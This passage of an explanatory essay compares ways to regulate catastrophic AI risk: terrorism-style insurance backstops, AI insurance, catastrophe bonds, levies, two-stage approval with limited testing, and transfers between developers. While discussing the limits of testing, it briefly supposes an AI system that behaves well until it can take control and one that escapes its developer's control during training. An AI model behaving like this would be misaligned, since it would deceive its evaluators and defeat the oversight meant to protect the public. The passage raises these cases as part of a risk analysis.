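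Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that makes insurers offer terrorism cover and shares the largest losses with them. The government charges nothing in advance. Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses and the insurers' deductibles come to $10 billion. The government pays 80% of the remaining $20 billion, or $16 billion. For an attack of this size, it must later collect 140% of what it paid, or $22.4 billion, through a nationwide surcharge on business insurance. Total payments under the programme are capped at $100 billion a year.

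No official has to estimate the odds of an attack to run this programme, although each insurer still has to decide what to charge for its own share. Copying the programme for AI would weaken deterrence, because an AI developer can prevent accidents and free cover would reduce its reason to do so. Shops that pay the surcharge could not have prevented the attack, so charging them afterwards does little to weaken deterrence. The surcharge also spreads the cost over everyone who buys insurance, so the developer responsible would pay only a small part of it.

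### The AI insurance market

Most insurers who cover AI risk have not priced it. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk falls under "silent" cover, cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for overseeing autonomous AI.

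Some insurers are now excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell cover for specific AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors. The limits are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.003% of the loss in the running example.

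Trout and colleagues believe coverage limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers pool data on incidents and agree on common standards. They doubt that records of past losses will be much use for setting premiums, because the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers would rely on tests of current models instead. For the largest disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, state support and catastrophe bonds.

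### What a bond's price can show

A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the interest, at a rate that depended on an independent score of its safety practices. After a disaster, the investors' money would go towards the damage.

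Investors usually want much more than the loss they expect. In the proposal, the yearly interest is

interest = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives interest of 10% to 14%. Multiples for past catastrophe bonds have ranged from about 2 to 5, with higher multiples for risks that are new or hard to model. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

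A regulator can't work out the probability from the interest alone, because the expected loss and the multiple are both unknown. Interest of 12% fits an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2, a loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or a loss of 1% and a multiple of 11. The multiple is high partly because investors dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. AI bonds would also lose money just when shares in technology companies fell, and investors would want extra interest for that. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers and regulators had assumed. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors didn't know how great the danger was.

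Comparing developers is more promising. If investors apply the same multiple to two companies and demand 12% from one and 6% from the other, they consider the first twice as risky. But they may apply a higher multiple to a secretive company than to an open one. Insurers add a similar surcharge when a risk is hard to judge, and Weil welcomes it because it rewards developers who let outsiders examine their models. However, a safe but secretive developer could pay more than a dangerous one that publishes everything, so the surcharge is not a Pigouvian levy.

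The prices would also be a poor guide to the probabilities in the running example. Suppose investors want at least 1% a year, however safe a bond appears. A bond with a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss and one with a 1 in 10 million chance would then both pay about 1%, although the levies for those two probabilities differ by a factor of 100. The risk of extinction would not affect the price, because an investor who expected extinction would have no use for the money whether or not she had bought the bond.

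## Testing before approval, when developer and regulator disagree

Before deciding whether everyone may use an AI system, a regulator can also make the developer test it on a small number of people. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that this works better than a tax when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In the model, the two sides see the same evidence and still disagree about the danger, much like the forecasters who barely changed their views after eight weeks of debate.

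### One developer, two periods

The developer in the model has already built its system. In the first period it can sell the system to everyone, to a few people or to nobody. Each user does a little harm to every household, so the harm grows in proportion to the number of users. A limited release may produce evidence about the size of that harm, and is more likely to do so if more people take part. The developer and the regulator both see the result. In the second period the developer chooses again and can still withdraw the system. Customers pay as much as the system is worth to them, so the developer's revenue equals the benefit to users. The developer bears at most one household's share of the harm to others.

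Without regulation, this developer releases too much. It tests first only if one more user would do more harm to the developer itself than the price that user pays. If a customer pays $200 and the harm falls equally on 100 million households, each customer would have to do more than $20 billion of harm before the developer tested first. Guerreiro and colleagues, however, point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026 to learn about its risks before wider use. This shows that limited releases are practical, but a developer's own share of the harm can hardly explain them. Concern for its reputation, which the economic model leaves out, is a likelier reason.

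### Damages and the optimist

Suppose the developer must pay for all the harm it does and agrees with the regulator about the odds. It then collects the whole benefit and expects to bear the whole cost, so it makes the right choice in both periods.

This fails when the developer and regulator disagree about the odds. In the running example, a developer who puts the added probability at 1 in 10 million expects to pay $1 million in damages. A regulator who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects $100 million of harm. If the system is worth $50 million, the developer releases it. By the regulator's estimate, the developer has undercounted the harm by $99 million, and society loses $50 million. A developer who is sure that nothing can go wrong ignores the damages, however large they are.

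This problem differs from the judgment-proof problem because it would arise even if the developer could pay $10 trillion in full. A regulator who knew the developer's odds could in principle multiply the damages by 100 to offset the developer's optimism, but the award would then be $1,000 trillion.

Trout expects the most successful developers to be optimists about catastrophe risk, but some of the highest published estimates of that risk come from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The relevant belief here is that of whoever decides on the release, and the surveys of researchers don't measure it.

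### A levy paid in advance

When a developer has to pay a levy before release, its optimism about the risk doesn't reduce what it owes. If the regulator charges $100 million, the developer of the $50 million system drops it, however safe it thinks the system is. A Pigouvian levy therefore works almost perfectly for a single release without a test, despite the disagreement. The small error comes from the developer's own share of the harm, which an optimist also underestimates. With 100 million households, correcting for this changes the levy by at most one part in 100 million.

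Testing creates a larger problem, because an optimist expects too much from the test. Suppose a test on 1 million people is certain to produce a result, and a smaller test produces one with a probability equal to the square root of its share of that million. The regulator estimates that each person in the test gains $100 and does $600 of harm to others, so testing on the full million would do $500 million of net harm. If the result is good, a general release brings a net gain of $500 million. Otherwise the system stays off the market. The regulator thinks a good result has a 40% chance, and the developer thinks 80%. A result is therefore worth $200 million to her and $400 million to the developer.

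She charges the developer $600 for each person in the test, so both sides count the same cost.

| People in the test | Chance of a result | Net harm of the test | Net gain, regulator's view | Net gain, developer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 20% | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| 160,000 | 40% | $80 million | 0 | $80 million |
| 1 million | 100% | $500 million | −$300 million | −$100 million |

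The regulator would choose to test on 40,000 people, but the developer would choose 160,000, at which point she thinks the test is worth nothing. To correct this, the levy must also charge the developer $200 million times the chance of getting a result, to offset how much it overvalues one. The developer would then choose 40,000 people and expect to gain $20 million. But the regulator can only calculate this extra charge if she knows that the developer's estimate is 80%. If the developer claims to share her view, it avoids the charge, tests on 160,000 people and expects to gain $80 million. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes paid in advance reach the best outcome when the regulator can observe the developer's beliefs, but not when she has to ask the developer what they are.

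The regulator could set a single tax rate that is right on average across developers. Suppose half of them value a result at $200 million and half at $400 million. The best single rate leads the first group to test on 14,400 people and the second on 57,600, when 40,000 would be right for both. The average net gain is $18 million, compared with $20 million at best. The tax falls short, as the proof establishes, but not by much in this case. The loss grows as developers' beliefs differ more.

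In the second period, once the test result is known, the best tax in the model is zero if the benefit exceeds the expected harm and the developer's whole revenue otherwise. Both work whatever the developer believes, because a tax of zero amounts to permission and a tax on all revenue amounts to a ban. A tax could also solve the first-period problem by acting as a permit for a test on 40,000 people. It would be zero for a test of that size, and for any other size it would take both the revenue from the test and whatever the developer could hope to earn later from its result.

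### Permission in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy without the tax. In the first stage, the regulator either allows a general release or limits the test to the number of people she thinks best, which is 40,000 in the example. After seeing the result, she either allows a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. Any developer at least as optimistic as she is wants to test on at least the 40,000 people she allows, so it tests on exactly that many. But a developer more pessimistic than the regulator would test on fewer people, and a maximum would not prevent that, so she would also need a minimum.

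Governments already allow similar testing in other industries. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, an arrangement known as a sandbox, and more than 50 regulators have copied it. American and German authorities run comparable programmes for self-driving cars. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes and bans some uses of AI, while the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues think the American approach makes sense if developers know the risks better than officials do and the two sides don't disagree much.

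### How much the regulator has to know

Some releases can't be undone, such as when a developer publishes the files needed to run a system and anyone can keep a copy. The regulator then has no second stage in which to use test results. In the model, the best policy is to allow the release if the benefit is at least as large as the expected harm and to forbid it otherwise. The regulator has to know which of the two is larger, but not by how much. The table applies this rule to the three probabilities in the running example.

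| Benefit of the release | Probability at which harm equals benefit | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 20 million | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| $50 million | 1 in 200,000 | Allow | Forbid | Forbid |
| $2 billion | 1 in 5,000 | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| $20 billion | 1 in 500 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Experts whose odds differ by a factor of 10,000 give the same advice about the first and last systems, but different advice about any system with a benefit between $1 million and $10 billion, a range that would include many commercial systems. Even in that range, the regulator has less to decide than she would in setting a levy. For the $2 billion system, she has to decide only whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than 1 in 5,000. If she is torn between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, she should forbid the release when she gives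 the higher figure more than a 20% chance of being right.

The cutoff for release also depends on the size of the loss. At $10 million a life, extinction would be a loss of $83,000 trillion. If that is the danger, the $20 billion system is worth releasing only at odds below about 1 in 4 million, and the experts in the last row would then disagree about whether to release it.

The rule also assumes that the regulator knows what the system is worth, but she usually has to rely on the developer for that figure. Suppose she is confident that each of two systems would cause $100 million of expected harm. One is worth $50 million and the other $500 million, but both developers claim $500 million. A levy of $100 million would stop the first system and let the second through without her having to check either claim. Weitzman's argument for a tax is that firms know the value of their own activity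 better than the state does, so it doesn't apply in a model where the state knows that value too.

The reduced need for information also applies mainly to yes-or-no decisions. To choose the size of a test, the regulator needs to know how much harm the test does. In the example, if she thought each person in the test added 100 times as much net harm, with everything else the same, the best number of people would fall from 40,000 to four. A test with four people would have a 0.2% chance of producing a result. The disagreement that made it hard to set a levy makes it just as hard to choose the size of the test, unless a very small test is nearly certain to be informative.

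### What a small test can reveal

A test helps only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the regulator thinks the $2 billion system is equally likely to be harmless or to add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $5 billion, so without a test she forbids it. If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11 and the expected harm to about $0.9 billion, so she can approve it. If the test catches only half of them, the expected harm after a clean result is still $3.3 billion. For this system, a clean result justifies approval only if the test catches at least three in four dangerous systems.

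Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm in the first period equals the long-run harm plus random error that averages zero. That seems reasonable for fraud or misinformation, which some users will encounter within weeks, but it is doubtful for the cases that frighten people most. A system that behaved well until it could take control would pass the test, as would one whose danger depended on how many people relied on it. If harm rose with the square of the number of users, a release to 1% of the public would show a ten-thousandth of the full harm.

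The model also assumes that a system causes no harm until it has users. A system that escaped its developer's control during training, or while only the staff were using it, would do its damage before the regulator's first decision. To cover that case, she would have to move the first stage back to the start of training, when there is no system to test and she has only forecasts. The second stage assumes that withdrawal works, but it doesn't if someone has stolen a copy during the test.

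The model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so "optimal" means optimal by her estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues take this assumption from earlier economic work. If she puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and forbids the $50 million system, the model counts a gain of $50 million. If the developer's estimate of 1 in 10 million was correct, society has instead lost $49 million. Two-stage approval carries out the regulator's judgement even if she is panicking. The case for it is therefore strongest where there is reason to think that commercial hopes have biased the developer's estimate, and weakest where the developer's estimate is lower because it has studied its own system more closely.

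### When the bill exceeds the revenue

In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and regulator agree about the odds, but cap the developer's payments in each period at its sales revenue for that period. Damages then fail in both periods, as they do with any judgment-proof developer. A developer with $2 billion of revenue and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it releases the system even though the expected harm is $10 billion.

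A levy paid in advance still works in the second period. The developer can't pay $10 billion, but the levy takes the whole $2 billion, which is enough to remove any reason to release the system. This is true in general, because the levy exceeds the revenue only when the harm exceeds the benefit, and the regulator wants to stop those releases. A developer therefore needs far less money for an advance levy to work than for damages to work.

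In the first period the advance levy fails too. In the earlier test, each person pays $100 and does $600 of harm. The regulator can take the $100 but can't collect the other $500. A test of any size then costs the developer nothing, so it tests on the full million people to be sure of a result. The developer and the regulator now both put the chance of a good result at 40%. At those odds, society has an expected loss of $300 million, when it could have had an expected gain of $20 million. Required testing with a limit of 40,000 people avoids this because it doesn't depend on collecting money.

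### Gans's case for prices

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, two technologies compete, as heavy-water and light-water reactors did in early nuclear power, and nobody knows at first whether either is harmful. He finds that in many cases charges after the event, especially liability, do better than restrictions in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues add that taxes set in advance reach the best outcome in Gans's model if nothing limits the taxes.

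The difference arises mainly because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same probability of harm. A firm that expects to pay damages therefore counts the same expected harm as the regulator, and a firm estimating the value of further research uses the same probability as she does. If his firms were as optimistic as the developer in the running example, liability would lose most of its effect on their decisions.

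Two of his other assumptions also favour prices. The first is that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, so a ban prevents them from finding out. The second is that the chance of use revealing the harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. Under this assumption, testing a technology on 1% of the economy and finding nothing wrong would lower the chance that it is harmful only from 50% to 49.7%. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a small release can be far more informative, and their case for testing before approval depends on this.

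Gans also assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of one step of technical progress. Suppose each step makes a technology worth another $100 to a user and the harm is $150. After one step the technology does more harm than good, but after two steps it is worth using even if the harm is real. A government may therefore do better by putting more research money into the leading technology than by prohibiting it or splitting the money evenly. This reasoning is sensible for pollution from cars, but it doesn't apply to a $10 trillion loss, let alone extinction, unless the benefits are on the same scale.

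### Payments between developers

Differences of opinion can even help a regulator if they come from different information. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a charge that lets each firm act on what it knows without telling anyone. Each firm receives

transfer = (its action − average action) × price

and pays if the result is negative. The regulator publishes a schedule of prices in advance, and the outcome for society determines which of them applies.

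One of their examples is an AI arms race, in which firms invest mainly to take business from one another. The price is negative, so firms that invest more than average pay those that invest less, and the payments always add up to zero. Suppose one firm invests 24 units and four others invest 19 each, for an average of 20. If things turn out well and the price is −$1 million per unit, the leader pays $4 million and each of the others receives $1 million. If they turn out badly and the price is −$50 million per unit, the leader pays $200 million and each of the others receives $50 million.

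A firm with private evidence of trouble expects the higher price and cuts back. A flat tax would give it no extra reason to do so. Firms also gain a reason to investigate dangers that affect the public but not their own profits. If they distrust one another's information, they rely more on their own, and the industry responds more strongly to the evidence. Andrei and Garlappi prove that, under their assumptions, no scheme can do better while the information stays with the firms.

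The regulator needs to know how much one more unit of investment worsens the outcome, but she doesn't have to forecast the outcome itself. The price is that effect multiplied by the value society puts on a change in the outcome. She can measure the effect for pollution, but for AI catastrophe it is close to the added probability that experts dispute, so the price schedule could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

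Optimism undermines this approach as much as it undermines ordinary damages. In the basic version, firms draw correct conclusions from different evidence, and in the version with distrust, they doubt their rivals' evidence but don't overrate their own chances. The proof also assumes so many firms that none can affect the average. With five developers, one more unit from the leader raises the average by a fifth of a unit, so the leader pays for only four fifths of it. A regulator could correct for this by raising the price by a quarter, but that wouldn't correct for the influence so large a firm has on the outcome itself.

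The scheme has an advantage if a disaster leaves the developers in business. Suppose the units are 100 equally dangerous training runs, and after a $10 trillion loss the regulator sets the price at each run's share, $100 billion. A developer with 24 runs would owe $2.4 trillion under ordinary liability but only $400 billion under the transfer, which a company with $500 billion of assets could pay if those assets kept their value. An extra run would still cost it nearly as much as under ordinary liability, so most of the incentive remains. But the victims get nothing, because the money goes to the four other developers, who trained the remaining 76 runs. If all five had trained 20 runs each, nobody would pay anything.

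After extinction no one could make or receive these payments, so the developers would ignore that outcome in their plans. If extinction accounted for half of the expected harm, the payments could reflect at most the other half. Andrei and Garlappi require an outcome that everyone can verify and don't address other cases. A regulator could instead tie the price to something that happens while the developers still exist, such as the number of serious incidents in a year. She would then have to decide how to infer the chance of catastrophe from each incident, which requires the same disputed ratio as Weil's punitive damages.
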